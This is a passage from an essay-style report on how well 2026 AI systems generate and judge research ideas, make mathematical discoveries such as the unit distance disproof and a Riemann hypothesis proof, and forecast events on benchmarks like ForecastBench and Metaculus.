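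These trials also give some idea of where AI falls short in research. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) gave AI systems the earlier literature and checked how often they arrived at the choices made in real papers. The systems fully matched 24% of the items about a paper's problem but only 5% of those about its method. Zhong and colleagues found a similar drop from problems to approaches. Part of the drop is to be expected, because two researchers with the same problem often choose different methods. Among the human papers on machine-learning systems, 28% shared a problem with a similar paper and only 4% shared an approach.

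Agreement with human researchers is an odd measure of creativity. Copernicus would have scored badly on a test of how well he anticipated the next few years of astronomy. In the study by Zhong and colleagues, Llama 4 Scout matched the largest number of human ideas but received the lowest ratings from reviewers. The study also found that proposals with no human counterpart had the lowest expected success, so most of those were probably weaker. But an average over ordinary proposals can't rule out that one of them is a breakthrough like Copernicus's.

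### Judging which ideas are promising

Choosing among ideas is a form of forecasting, and the models tested so far are not very good at it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) collected 92 pairs of AI safety proposals on which experienced researchers had a clear preference. Other researchers agreed with that preference an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model, agreed 60% of the time, with a margin of error of about 10 points, so its result was barely distinguishable from chance. It did better, at 69%, when the two proposals answered different questions. A commenter on *TASTE* objected that people had only about ten minutes per proposal and that the model did little reasoning and no web searches. Both the people and the model might do better with more effort.

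Language models also tend to approve unsound proposals. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B recognised every sound proposal but only 5% of the unsound ones. A more aggressive prompt raised the share of unsound proposals it recognised to 56%, but the model then rejected a quarter of the sound ones. The prompt made the model harsher more than it improved its ability to tell sound proposals from unsound ones.

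*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) had six leading models propose a total of 415 experiments based on seven recent papers, and another AI system attempted to run them all. AI auditors judged 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new, and 73 of those also non-obvious and beyond the original paper. But there was little sign that the models could identify their best experiments, since their top choices were not clearly better than the ones they had written first.

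Results are better for smaller decisions. According to *6/4*, a newsletter's account of Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic gave its Mythos model records of real research in which a person had made a mistake and asked it what to do next. The model chose a better step than the person 64% of the time. This doesn't show that the model is the better researcher, because Anthropic picked only cases where the person had made a mistake. According to the same account, AI is clearly worse than humans at deciding which problems to pursue.

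Most of these studies treat human judgment as the standard, but human judgment is biased. In the study by Bao and colleagues, scientists were more willing to adopt hypotheses that resembled their own, even though they rated those hypotheses less novel. A machine that learned to satisfy such judges might become less creative.

### Whether low diversity matters

Solving a scientific problem often takes only one idea that works, so a system that repeats itself wastes most of its attempts. Suppose each distinct idea independently has a 1% chance of solving a problem. A hundred different ideas have about a 63% chance of including a solution. If the hundred answers are variations on five ideas, the chance is about 5%.

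But people can prompt a model for more varied answers. In *Breaking Homogeneity*, Moon (2026) used a program to evolve sets of personas, which are descriptions of different people for the model to imitate. On the Alternative Uses Task, these personas raised the diversity of answers by 79% and originality by 26% compared with asking the question alone, and nearly all the answers remained valid. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that personas helped, and that personas of ordinary people worked better than those of famous creative figures.

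Neither result shows that a prompted model is as varied as a crowd of humans. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, compared metaphors by human writers with metaphors by three models that imitated those writers' backgrounds. The best model reached 75% of the diversity of people working without AI. Writing in the personas' native languages made the models' metaphors more varied, but still less varied than the humans'. Raising the temperature, which makes improbable words more likely, made only one model much more varied, partly because it produced gibberish, with about one word in seven missing from the dictionary. However, these personas copied real people, while Moon's program searched for personas that would make the answers differ, which seems the better method for producing variety.

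Zhong and colleagues have more direct evidence on scientific ideas. They scored diversity by how few elements a proposal shared with similar ones from the same group. A set of 300 proposals on machine-learning systems, which the model K2 Horizon wrote without further guidance, scored 49%. Assigning topics and letting later agents see earlier proposals raised the score to 85%, within half a point of the human papers, though no group of AI proposals passed the human level. The proposals' overlap with the ideas people went on to publish rose only from 0.9% to 1.3%, compared with 13.6% among the human papers, so lack of variety was evidently not the main reason the overlap was low.

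Combining models from different developers is another remedy, though the convergence that Patel and colleagues found would make it less effective over time. A superintelligence that knew it kept returning to "quasar" could more simply draw its starting points at random from a dictionary or from the whole scientific literature. Low output diversity in AI is therefore unlikely to give humans a lasting advantage.

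Variety still produces more bad ideas along with the good ones, and something has to sort them. In mathematics, a proof checker can do this with little effort, so thousands of poor attempts do little harm. Researchers in Si and colleagues' study needed 100 hours per idea, and at that rate testing a hundred ideas would take one person about five years of full-time work. In computing, AI systems can now do much of that work themselves, but they can't speed up a ten-year study of a drug's side effects. In slow fields like that, a system that proposes brilliant ideas but can't tell which they are would lose much of its advantage.

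## What AI discoveries show about scientific creativity

AI made its most striking discoveries of 2026 in mathematics, where a proof checker can sort good ideas from bad. They include the disproof of Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July, and proofs of VP ≠ VNP and the Riemann hypothesis in November. People posed all four problems. The discoveries differ in how new the ideas were and how many of those ideas came from the machine.

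### The idea behind the unit distance disproof

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with spacing 1 gives about 2*n* pairs, because most points have four neighbours at distance 1 and each pair contains two points. Erdős did better by using a different distance on the same grid. Most points have 12 others exactly 5 units away, such as the points 5 steps across, or 3 across and 4 up. Shrinking the grid until that distance becomes 1 gives about 6*n* pairs.

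To find distances that occur often, mathematicians treat grid points as Gaussian integers, numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. Some ordinary primes then split into two factors, such as 5 = (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*). Combining these factors in different ways gives points at the same distance from zero: (2 + *i*)² = 3 + 4*i*, (2 − *i*)² = 3 − 4*i*, and 5 itself. Quarter turns of these three give the other nine grid points at that distance.

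Including the prime 13 doubles the number of neighbours from 12 to 24. But the distance rises from 5 to about 18, so the grid needs roughly 13 times as many points. The next suitable prime, 17, doubles the neighbours again but multiplies the number of points needed by 17. Since each doubling requires a larger increase in points than the last, the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than *n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better.

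OpenAI's model found one that does:

1. Replace the Gaussian integers with a richer number system, in which each number has many coordinates.
2. Keep the primes fixed and move to larger and larger number systems, chosen so that the same few primes split into more and more factors.
3. Each doubling of the neighbours now costs about the same as the last, so the advantage over *n* never fades.
4. Keep one complex coordinate of each number, which gives a point in the plane. In these systems, a difference of size 1 in one coordinate has size 1 in all of them, so the unit distances survive.

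Number theorists had known since the 1960s that suitable systems exist. The result is at least *n*^(1+δ) pairs for infinitely many *n*, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014.

OpenAI (2026) ran a general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős's problems. Its researchers gave the model the conjecture and left it to work on its own, according to Science News' *AI cracked an Erdős math problem. Now experts want guardrails*. Nine mathematicians then checked and simplified the proof.

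### How original the disproof was

The creative step was to let the number systems grow while the primes stayed fixed. In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues explain why people missed it. The natural extension of Erdős's method is to pick one richer number system and use larger and larger primes in it. Sawin shows that this gives Erdős's old answer for every system, so nothing suggests that the choice of system matters. Jacob Tsimerman had tried to build a counterexample from a series of systems, but kept the number of coordinates bounded. He had thought of letting that number grow, but found the idea "very scary" because such attempts take a long time and often fail.

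Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, suggests a way to measure how hard such an idea is to find. Suppose an expert could work out a proof in time *t* after receiving a hint *k* bits long. Without the hint, the expert could try all 2^*k* possible hints, so the difficulty is roughly 2^*k* + *t*. Gowers thinks three short hints would have taken an expert much of the way:

- Look for a counterexample.
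- Generalise the best known construction.
- Try number systems with more and more coordinates, but primes of limited size.

The first hint helps more than it seems to, because nearly everyone believed the conjecture. Gowers still guesses that the hints are fairly short in total. He suspects that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's 2010 solution of a closely related problem would have needed much longer hints, because it used several surprising ideas.

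On this measure, a machine that can try a thousand times as many hints as a person will reach hints only about ten bits longer. If trying more hints were AI's only advantage, it would keep solving problems like this one but fail at those that need a long chain of unexpected ideas.

The other mathematicians disagree about how much credit the model deserves. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that experts like those who studied the proof would have found a counterexample with similar effort, but nobody had a reason to assemble them. Arul Shankar concludes that AI models can have "original ingenious ideas". Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI made a more modest claim in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, saying that the model had not invented anything fundamentally new. These views are compatible if the model combined old tools in a new way. Wood's point makes the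 mathematics look easier, but creativity also includes recognizing that an unpopular direction is worth the effort.

### The Jacobian counterexample

The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939, concerns maps that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length by adding and multiplying. It held that if one can work backwards from output to input near every point, one can do so for the whole map, so no two inputs give the same output.

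Anthropic's Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a map on three numbers that sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same output, (−1/4, 0, 0). Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced it in July after his friend Akhil Mathew asked about the problem. Independent checks appeared the same day, including *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026).

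The mathematician Andrew Blumberg was unimpressed. The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery* reports his view that there are a lot of polynomials to check, which is hard for people but not for machines. But Terence Tao's blog post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (What's new, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that simply checking many maps would have worked. For a typical map of this size, well over a thousand coefficients would have to cancel exactly, several times the number that can be chosen freely. There are also far too many candidates to check, since three polynomials of degree seven in three variables have 360 coefficients between them. Even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be more than 10^171 maps.

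Tao begins explaining why the map works with school algebra. The cubic (*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)(*x* − 3) can be split into a linear factor and a quadratic factor in three ways, so someone who sees only the product can't tell which pair was multiplied. But if the product changes slightly, someone who knows the original pair can work out the new one, as long as the two factors share no root. The multiplication can therefore be reversed for small changes but not in general, which is what a counterexample needs. The hard part is finding a slice of the space of such pairs that is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. One exists, but Tao says he has no fully satisfying geometric explanation for it.

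Mathematicians worked out this explanation after the announcement, so it doesn't show how Fable found the map. Fable may have used the same idea or a cruder guided search. The counterexample is therefore weaker evidence of insight than the unit distance disproof, for which a record of the model's reasoning exists.

### Two proofs about every possible case

A counterexample needs only one object with the right properties, but a proof of VP ≠ VNP has to rule out every possible shortcut for a calculation, including those nobody has thought of. For a square table of numbers with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a 13-by-13 table, each is a sum of more than six billion products. Mathematicians have long had a quick method for the determinant, and in 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that none exists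 for the permanent. Anthropic and OpenAI both released AI-written proofs of the conjecture in November 2026. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes Anthropic as crediting the discovery to an internal Claude model. The two proofs came out about six hours apart and take different approaches, according to РБК-Україна's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*. Both passed checks in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step of a proof.

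A person was more involved in solving the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that he steered the search towards certain approaches while Claude proposed and developed arguments, and that Claude far outpaced him near the end. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* quotes the mathematician Steven Strogatz, who called them "a very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse". Independent teams confirmed the Lean proof within a day.

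Part of the argument is now clear. In December Olga Holtz, a mathematician at Berkeley, published a six-page note that replaces the Riemann hypothesis with a question about a weighted sum over prime numbers, sampled only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) explains that if the hypothesis were false, the sum would sometimes exceed a certain ceiling, so proving that it stays below the ceiling would prove the hypothesis.

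Holtz doesn't prove that the sum stays below the ceiling, which is the harder part. The full proof does this with a long chain of "theta lifts", a known way of converting one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Early reconstructions credit Claude with suggesting this chain and treat it as the decisive creative step. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has explained the main argument in 15 steps. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes one central idea as building objects that are highly divisible but limited in size. Together, these properties restrict what the objects can be, just as a whole number that is divisible by 1,000 and smaller than 1,000 can only be zero or negative.

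In March 2026, before anyone knew the answer, Tao said he expected a proof to need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two separate areas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. By Rubinstein's account, the proof links the distribution of primes to elliptic curves and theta functions in a surprising way, which suggests a new connection. It is unclear whether the proof also contains a new type of mathematics. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating thought at first glance that it used "completely different ingredients" from OpenAI's October proof of a weaker version, in which researchers had found many familiar ideas. His colleague James Maynard thought it was too early to say how much was theory-building and how much was existing technique, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics'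 greatest challenge*.

Tao was disappointed with the work, comparing it to strip-mining and saying that mathematicians had learned "almost nothing mathematically" from it, as The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* reports. That judgement may not last, given how much Holtz and Rubinstein drew from it within two weeks. But finding a proof is different from making it intelligible, and people did much of the latter, though Holtz had help from ChatGPT.

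In May, Gowers bet that AI would soon solve problems that nobody could dismiss as easier than expected. The Riemann hypothesis seems to be such a problem, and its proof is hard to attribute to patience alone.

### Extending a known technique

Some of the year's records required much less originality. An elliptic curve is an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ + *Ax* + *B*. Drawing lines through known solutions in fractions can produce others, and the curve's rank is the number of independent infinite families of solutions. Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and nobody reached 29 until 2024. In August 2026 Alpöge, the cryptographer Ava Howell and Claude found curves of rank at least 30 and 31 within three days of each other, according to Spider's Web's *Matematycy bili ten rekord latami. Claude potrzebował kilku dni* (2026). By November AI-assisted searches had reached 32.

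Spektrum's *Zahlentheorie* reprints a simple prompt that defines rank, then asks for a curve of rank at least 30 and 30 independent points to prove it. Anyone with the right software can check the points. But Quanta Magazine reported in November that these searches used a technique that Elkies pioneered in 2006, and presented the race as a sign of AI's current limits. A higher record also can't settle the deeper question of whether ranks have a maximum, because no single curve can show that they rise without limit.

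Many combinations of old ideas fall between a record like this and the Riemann proof. In August, Claude, Alpöge and a colleague named Furman proved that more than two thirds of the zeta function's zeros lie on the line where Riemann expected all of them to be. The previous proven share was slightly more than 5/12. Ye (2026), in *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line*, points out that both main ingredients had been available for more than two decades, and asks whether people could have combined them 26 years before Claude. If so, human mathematicians had been overlooking results within their reach. AI might then run short of easy discoveries, although the November proofs suggest that it doesn't depend on them.

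Famous successes also make AI's success rate look higher than it is. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes a broader trial in which mathematicians tried Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It slightly improved on the best known result in 23, matched it in 36 and fell short in the other eight. That trial took place in 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since. IO+'s *How a mathematician watched AI grow from servant to grandmaster* (2026) reports that Tom Verhoeff, a retired mathematician in Eindhoven, got nothing useful in March when he asked AI to prove a conjecture from 1965 from scratch. When he repeated the experiment in September with a Claude model, it produced two new core ideas within hours, which led to a proof of under 30 pages. His earlier proof, which he developed in close work with AI, ran to about 150.

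### Where experiments set the pace

In biology, an idea found in a day can still need years of testing. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial machinery that biologists use to edit genes. The search took about 20,000 agent-hours, roughly the number of hours a person works in ten years. As of early October, nobody knew what the system does. Finding out requires laboratory work, because a DNA sequence that looks like a known system may behave differently in a cell.

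Who made the discovery is also disputed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN in October that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search to a greater degree than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that Claude does not train on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot read them. If both accounts are right, two groups found the same thing independently. The agents' finding would still be creative in Boden's weaker sense, which requires only that an idea be new to whoever has it, but it would show less about what the agents can do without human direction.

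Drug development shows the delay most clearly. On 9 September 2026, Insilico Medicine gave the first patient in a Phase 3 trial a dose of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that it found with AI. The company calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well. Doctors have to wait to see whether patients' lungs get worse, and greater intelligence would not make the disease progress faster.

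Suppose a drug takes one year to design and nine to test. A machine that designs it in an afternoon shortens the process only from ten years to nine. Better judgement could help more than faster design. Raising the share of candidates that pass their trials from one in ten to one in two would cut the average number a company needs for each success from ten to two. A superintelligence could also design trials that need fewer patients or find an early sign that a drug is working. Researchers would still have to confirm that the early sign predicts recovery, which takes years the first time.

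These delays affect human scientists too, so they don't give people an advantage over machines, but they do limit how far ahead a machine can get in a fixed time. After five years, a superintelligent biologist might have far better ideas than anyone else but have finished only a few more trials.

### Whether AI only solves problems that people pose

A common objection to these achievements is that AI solves problems but doesn't choose them. Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, and the other three problems date from 1939, 1946 and 1979. Daniel Litt, one of the mathematicians who reviewed the unit distance proof, observes that the best autonomous AI mathematics so far has come from working through lists of open problems. A human mathematician instead picks a few questions out of curiosity and tries to understand them deeply. OpenAI itself ended its May announcement by saying that people choose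 the problems that matter. A machine that could solve any problem but never came up with a worthwhile one would fall short of humans in one part of scientific creativity, so the objection bears on the uniformity claim.

Solving a hard problem involves posing smaller ones. Nobody asked OpenAI's model whether number systems with ever more coordinates could produce unit distances. In its recorded reasoning, it considered that this complexity might be "a source of possible counterexamples" and decided to look closer. Shankar notes that the model spent most of its effort trying to disprove a conjecture that nearly everyone believed. It chose that direction itself, although people set the goal.

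The record of AI discoveries also reflects what developers ask models to do. Companies can easily measure progress on a list of famous problems, but they have no such list for new questions. The models in Kanke's study could propose good experiments but not reliably pick out their best ones, so they seem worse at judging questions than at producing them. Such judgement is hard to teach because a question's value may not become clear for decades.

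People still seem to open many of the new directions in science. Mint's *Learning on the job is crucial for certain professions* reports that a young mathematician named Stadlmann published a proof about gaps between primes, and that several AI companies announced stronger numbers within days. AI may have been able to find the result without her, but the companies announced their numbers only after she had shown what was possible.

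Another version of the objection is that AI doesn't change a field's concepts. Boden's three kinds of creativity make this easier to assess:

| Discovery | Closest kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance disproof | Combining ideas | Joined geometry to a distant part of number theory |
| Jacobian counterexample | Exploring the rules | Found an object that existing definitions already allowed |
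| High-rank elliptic curves | Exploring the rules | Pushed a known search technique further |
| CRISPR-like system | Exploring the rules | Searched existing databases |
| Riemann hypothesis | Combining ideas, perhaps more | Linked primes to elliptic curves and theta functions |
| VP ≠ VNP | Unclear | May belong to a new general framework |

None of these is clearly a change of rules like Copernicus's, though the November results in theoretical computer science come closest. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that many of them share a framework based on the geometry of tensors, which are tables of numbers with any number of dimensions. One of that week's results settles a question open since 1969 by showing that the number of steps needed to multiply two large square tables grows as the 2.25th power of their width. A framework that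 solves several old problems at once looks more like theory-building than a single clever proof does. However, mathematicians had studied such questions through tensors for decades, so it isn't yet clear how much of the framework is new.

The lack of a clear example is only weak evidence of a lasting limit, because changes of rules are rare among human scientists too, and people often recognise them late. Évariste Galois's work on equations, now a foundation of algebra, was published only in 1846, 14 years after his death. AI has been solving prominent open problems for only about half a year. Gowers is cautious about what the unit distance result shows, but he guesses that AI will soon reach a high level at building theories and asking interesting questions.

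A more direct test would be to train a model only on texts written before a discovery and see whether it makes the discovery. For example, physicists had the main evidence for general relativity before 1915, so a model trained only on earlier texts could try to arrive at the theory. Open problems already provide a similar test, because their solutions can't be in the training data. But they mostly test whether a model can answer known questions, while the historical test could show whether it would change a field's concepts.

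If a model trained only on text from before 1915 failed, the result would be hard to interpret. Far less text survives from that period than today's models learn from, so the model might fail because it was weak. A success would need careful checking, because later notes and modern editions can easily slip into a collection of old books. The experimenters could also reveal too much in their question. Asking the model to explain Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity would tell it both the problem and the kind of answer that Le Verrier missed.

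## Strategic foresight as prediction

The first part of strategic foresight is judging uncertain outcomes. This is easier to test than scientific creativity because forecasts can be checked against what happens. By late 2026, the best AI systems were about as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. That is a big change from 2025, but far short of the lead machines have over humans in chess. The next section, "Strategic foresight as long-run decision making", covers acting on forecasts over many steps.

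### How to score a forecast

A single forecast seldom proves much. If someone gives a candidate a 70% chance and the candidate loses, the forecast may still have been sound, because 70% chances fail three times in ten. Testers therefore average over many questions, usually with the Brier score:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*pᵢ* − *oᵢ*)²

Here *N* is the number of questions, *pᵢ* is the stated probability of event *i*, and *oᵢ* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives rain an 80% chance on Monday and a 30% chance on Tuesday, and it rains only on Monday, the squared errors are 0.2² = 0.04 and 0.3² = 0.09, so the Brier score is 0.065. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, and someone who is certain and wrong every time scores 1.

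The Brier score rewards honesty. If an event really has a 70% chance, a forecaster who says *p* can expect a score of

0.7(1 − *p*)² + 0.3*p*² = (*p* − 0.7)² + 0.21

This is lowest when *p* is 0.7, so exaggerating and hedging both make the expected score worse. The remaining 0.21 is irreducible error, which "Limits that more intelligence cannot remove" discusses.

Brier scores are comparable only when the questions are equally hard. Anyone can score close to zero by predicting that the sun will rise.

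### Superforecasters and unanswered questions

The usual human standard is the superforecaster, someone with a record of being among the most accurate forecasters. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers identified the first superforecasters in forecasting tournaments in the 2010s. According to an Economist article in Hindustan Times, Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could tell which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

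A fair test of forecasting needs questions whose answers nobody knows yet. A language model may have read about past events in its training data, so it could answer correctly from memory. Testers can choose events that happened after the training data ends, but a model that searches the web may still find pages written after the outcome. *Programming Prescience* (2026) describes this problem, temporal leakage, as a reason people struggle to trust evaluations of AI forecasters. Questions about the future avoid it, but testers have to wait for the answers.

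### How AI forecasting systems work

Most of the best AI forecasters are ordinary language models inside a program that guides their research. Cassi AI's system had the best overall score on ForecastBench, a continuing test of AI forecasters, in July 2026. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, it works roughly as follows:

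1. The system breaks the question into sub-questions and writes search queries for them.
2. It retrieves current information and discards whatever is old or irrelevant.
3. Several language models each make a forecast.
4. Another model examines their reasoning and produces the final probability.

In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander asked a similar system from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The system consulted 212 sources and answered 7%, taking five minutes and costing $8. It noted, among other reasons, that more than 200 viruses cause colds and that even the COVID lockdowns reduced one common type only modestly. A rival system from the company Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. Their agreement is reassuring, but all three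 could be wrong in the same way, and nobody can check until 2040.

Combining forecasts helps because errors partly cancel. Suppose one model gives an event a 60% chance, another gives it 90%, and the event happens. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.085, while the averaged forecast of 75% scores 0.0625. The averaged forecast never scores worse than the average of the separate scores, but it can score worse than the best forecaster, as it does here. Adding weak forecasters therefore eventually makes the combined forecast worse. In a contest in summer 2026, a team of the ten best AI forecasters nearly matched a team of human professionals, while a team of all 274 lost clearly.

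The main advantage of AI forecasting systems seems to be how much research they can do. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In Telling the Future (2026), he explains why he changed his mind. He still thinks AI has worse judgement than people, but he now suspects that human forecasters often use judgement in place of analysis they have no time to do. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. He also reports that these systems sometimes misapply probability, rely too heavily on their own reasoning or miss connections, as people do.

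### The parity result on ForecastBench

Each round of ForecastBench has 500 questions. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from records such as share prices and counts of armed conflicts. The other half are market questions from forecasting sites, including prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 costs 36 cents, the price implies a chance of about 36%.

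In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, announced that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, meaning that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were 0.14 to 0.16. A test with too few questions can miss a real difference, so these results don't prove that the systems are as accurate as superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, the first time an AI system had done so. The institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill because they often concern new, one-off events.

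Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast* (2026). It points out that the human forecasts date from July 2024 and that the superforecasters worked largely alone with little chance to update, although research shows that teams do better than individuals. But the benchmark uses the median of their forecasts, which already removes many individual errors. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* complained, conversely, that comparing one model with the median of a crowd is unfair to the model. This applies less to Cassi, whose system combines several models.

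The humans and the AI systems also answered different questions. ForecastBench adjusts for this on market questions by subtracting the market's Brier score from each forecaster's. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) gives the figures. The 39 superforecasters forecast once, and 57 of their market questions have resolved. On those questions, they scored 0.0830 and the market scored 0.1003, a lead of 0.0173 for the superforecasters. Cassi's system led the market by 0.0220 on its own, later questions. The 0.0047 difference between the two leads is tiny compared with the uncertainty in Cassi's lead alone, which has a 95% confidence interval of 0.0055 to 0.0403. Cassi's higher rank is therefore very weak evidence that its system is better than the superforecasters.

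Even the published scores require careful interpretation. They use an index that gives 50 for always forecasting 50% and 100 for perfect foresight. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) reported that superforecasters led the best AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August the superforecasters' score had fallen to 75.6, although their forecasts hadn't changed. As Dominus explains, the index depends on the difficulty of the whole question pool, which had increased.

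The Forecasting Research Institute promised a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026, which would remove the two-year gap. No results from it seem to have appeared by early December.

### Whether the forecasters add anything to the market price

On market questions, ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. A system could do quite well by repeating that price. Good Judgment notes that forecasts by an older model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was given.

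Dominus checked whether 527 forecasters improved on the market. Of these, 442 did significantly worse, and none did reliably better after a correction for the number of tests. The correction matters because some forecasters will appear to beat the market by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and both passed the test without the correction. Dominus considers the uncorrected test fair for these two because other people had already singled them out.

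This analysis is slightly too harsh on the forecasters because it compares them with the market price on the due date, which is ten days newer than the price they saw. On questions where both prices are known, the older price has a worse Brier score (0.0843) than the newer one (0.0767), so Cassi's system and the superforecasters may have improved on the price they saw by more than these results suggest.

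ForecastBench also runs its own simpler models with and without the market price. They score about 51.5 on the index without it, barely better than always forecasting 50%, and 68.1 with it. Copying the price exactly would score 70.9. These models lack the research tools of the leading systems, so the result is only weak evidence of what Cassi can do, but it shows how much of a respectable score can come from the market. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about general-purpose models, and reports that superforecasters added far more information, though it had only one round of human forecasts.

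Some people have nevertheless made money by betting on AI forecasts. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, according to the Hindustan Times article. This is compatible with Dominus's findings because a trader can choose to bet only where the price looks wrong, while ForecastBench requires a forecast on every question. About half of its market questions have prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, which leaves little room for improvement. Newspapers are also less likely to report on traders whose systems lost money.

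Good Judgment cites a Financial Times test as evidence that AI forecasters rely on markets. An AI system only matched the market on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, and according to its explanations, it relied heavily on market-based trackers. Before the September 2025 cut, superforecasters kept their probability of a cut at 100%, while the market's stayed in the low 90s. The superforecasters were right, but their advantage was small, since a 92% forecast would have had a squared error of only 0.08², or 0.0064. One correct forecast also can't show that their certainty was justified.

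### Contests against live opponents

The forecasting site Metaculus compares people and AI systems on the same questions at the same time. On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the site's seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. Hundreds of entrants predicted outcomes such as the price of Brent crude oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. Jeffrey Liang built the winning system in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. In July, forecasters on Metaculus had put the chance of an AI win that season at 15%, according to Alexander.

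The Cup's human entrants may not be the world's best forecasters. A season also has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a great deal. Partway through the summer, only two of the humans and two of the AI systems from the spring's top ten were in the top ten again. De Neufville compares such tournaments to exhibition matches.

Metaculus also runs a more careful comparison between ten professional forecasters, whom it calls Pros, and the ten best AI systems from a larger tournament. It hides the Pros' forecasts so that the AI systems can't copy them, then combines each group's forecasts into a team forecast. A score of zero means that the teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means that the Pros did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the record:

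| Season | AI team's average score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the AI team almost closed the gap, and neither of the last two results is statistically significant. Among individuals, the best people still led in the summer, when four of the ten Pros beat every AI system, down from nine in the spring.

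The size of the Pros' lead in the spring contest depends on the measure. They did better on 64% of the 99 shared questions but were only slightly ahead on average, because many of the AI team's wins were larger (Metaculus, 2026). The confidence interval for the average difference ran from −4.87 to 2.37. With that much variation between questions, Metaculus would need more than 800 questions to confirm a gap as small as 1.25. If AI systems are overtaking the best human forecasters, contests of this size will take several seasons to show it, unless the lead becomes large.

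### Picking ventures on Kickstarter

A larger gap appeared in a test closer to business strategy. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked people and language models to predict which of 30 US technology projects would raise the most money on Kickstarter, a website where the public funds new products. The projects were still raising funds in late 2025, and the researchers published the predictions before the results were known.

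The test worked as follows:

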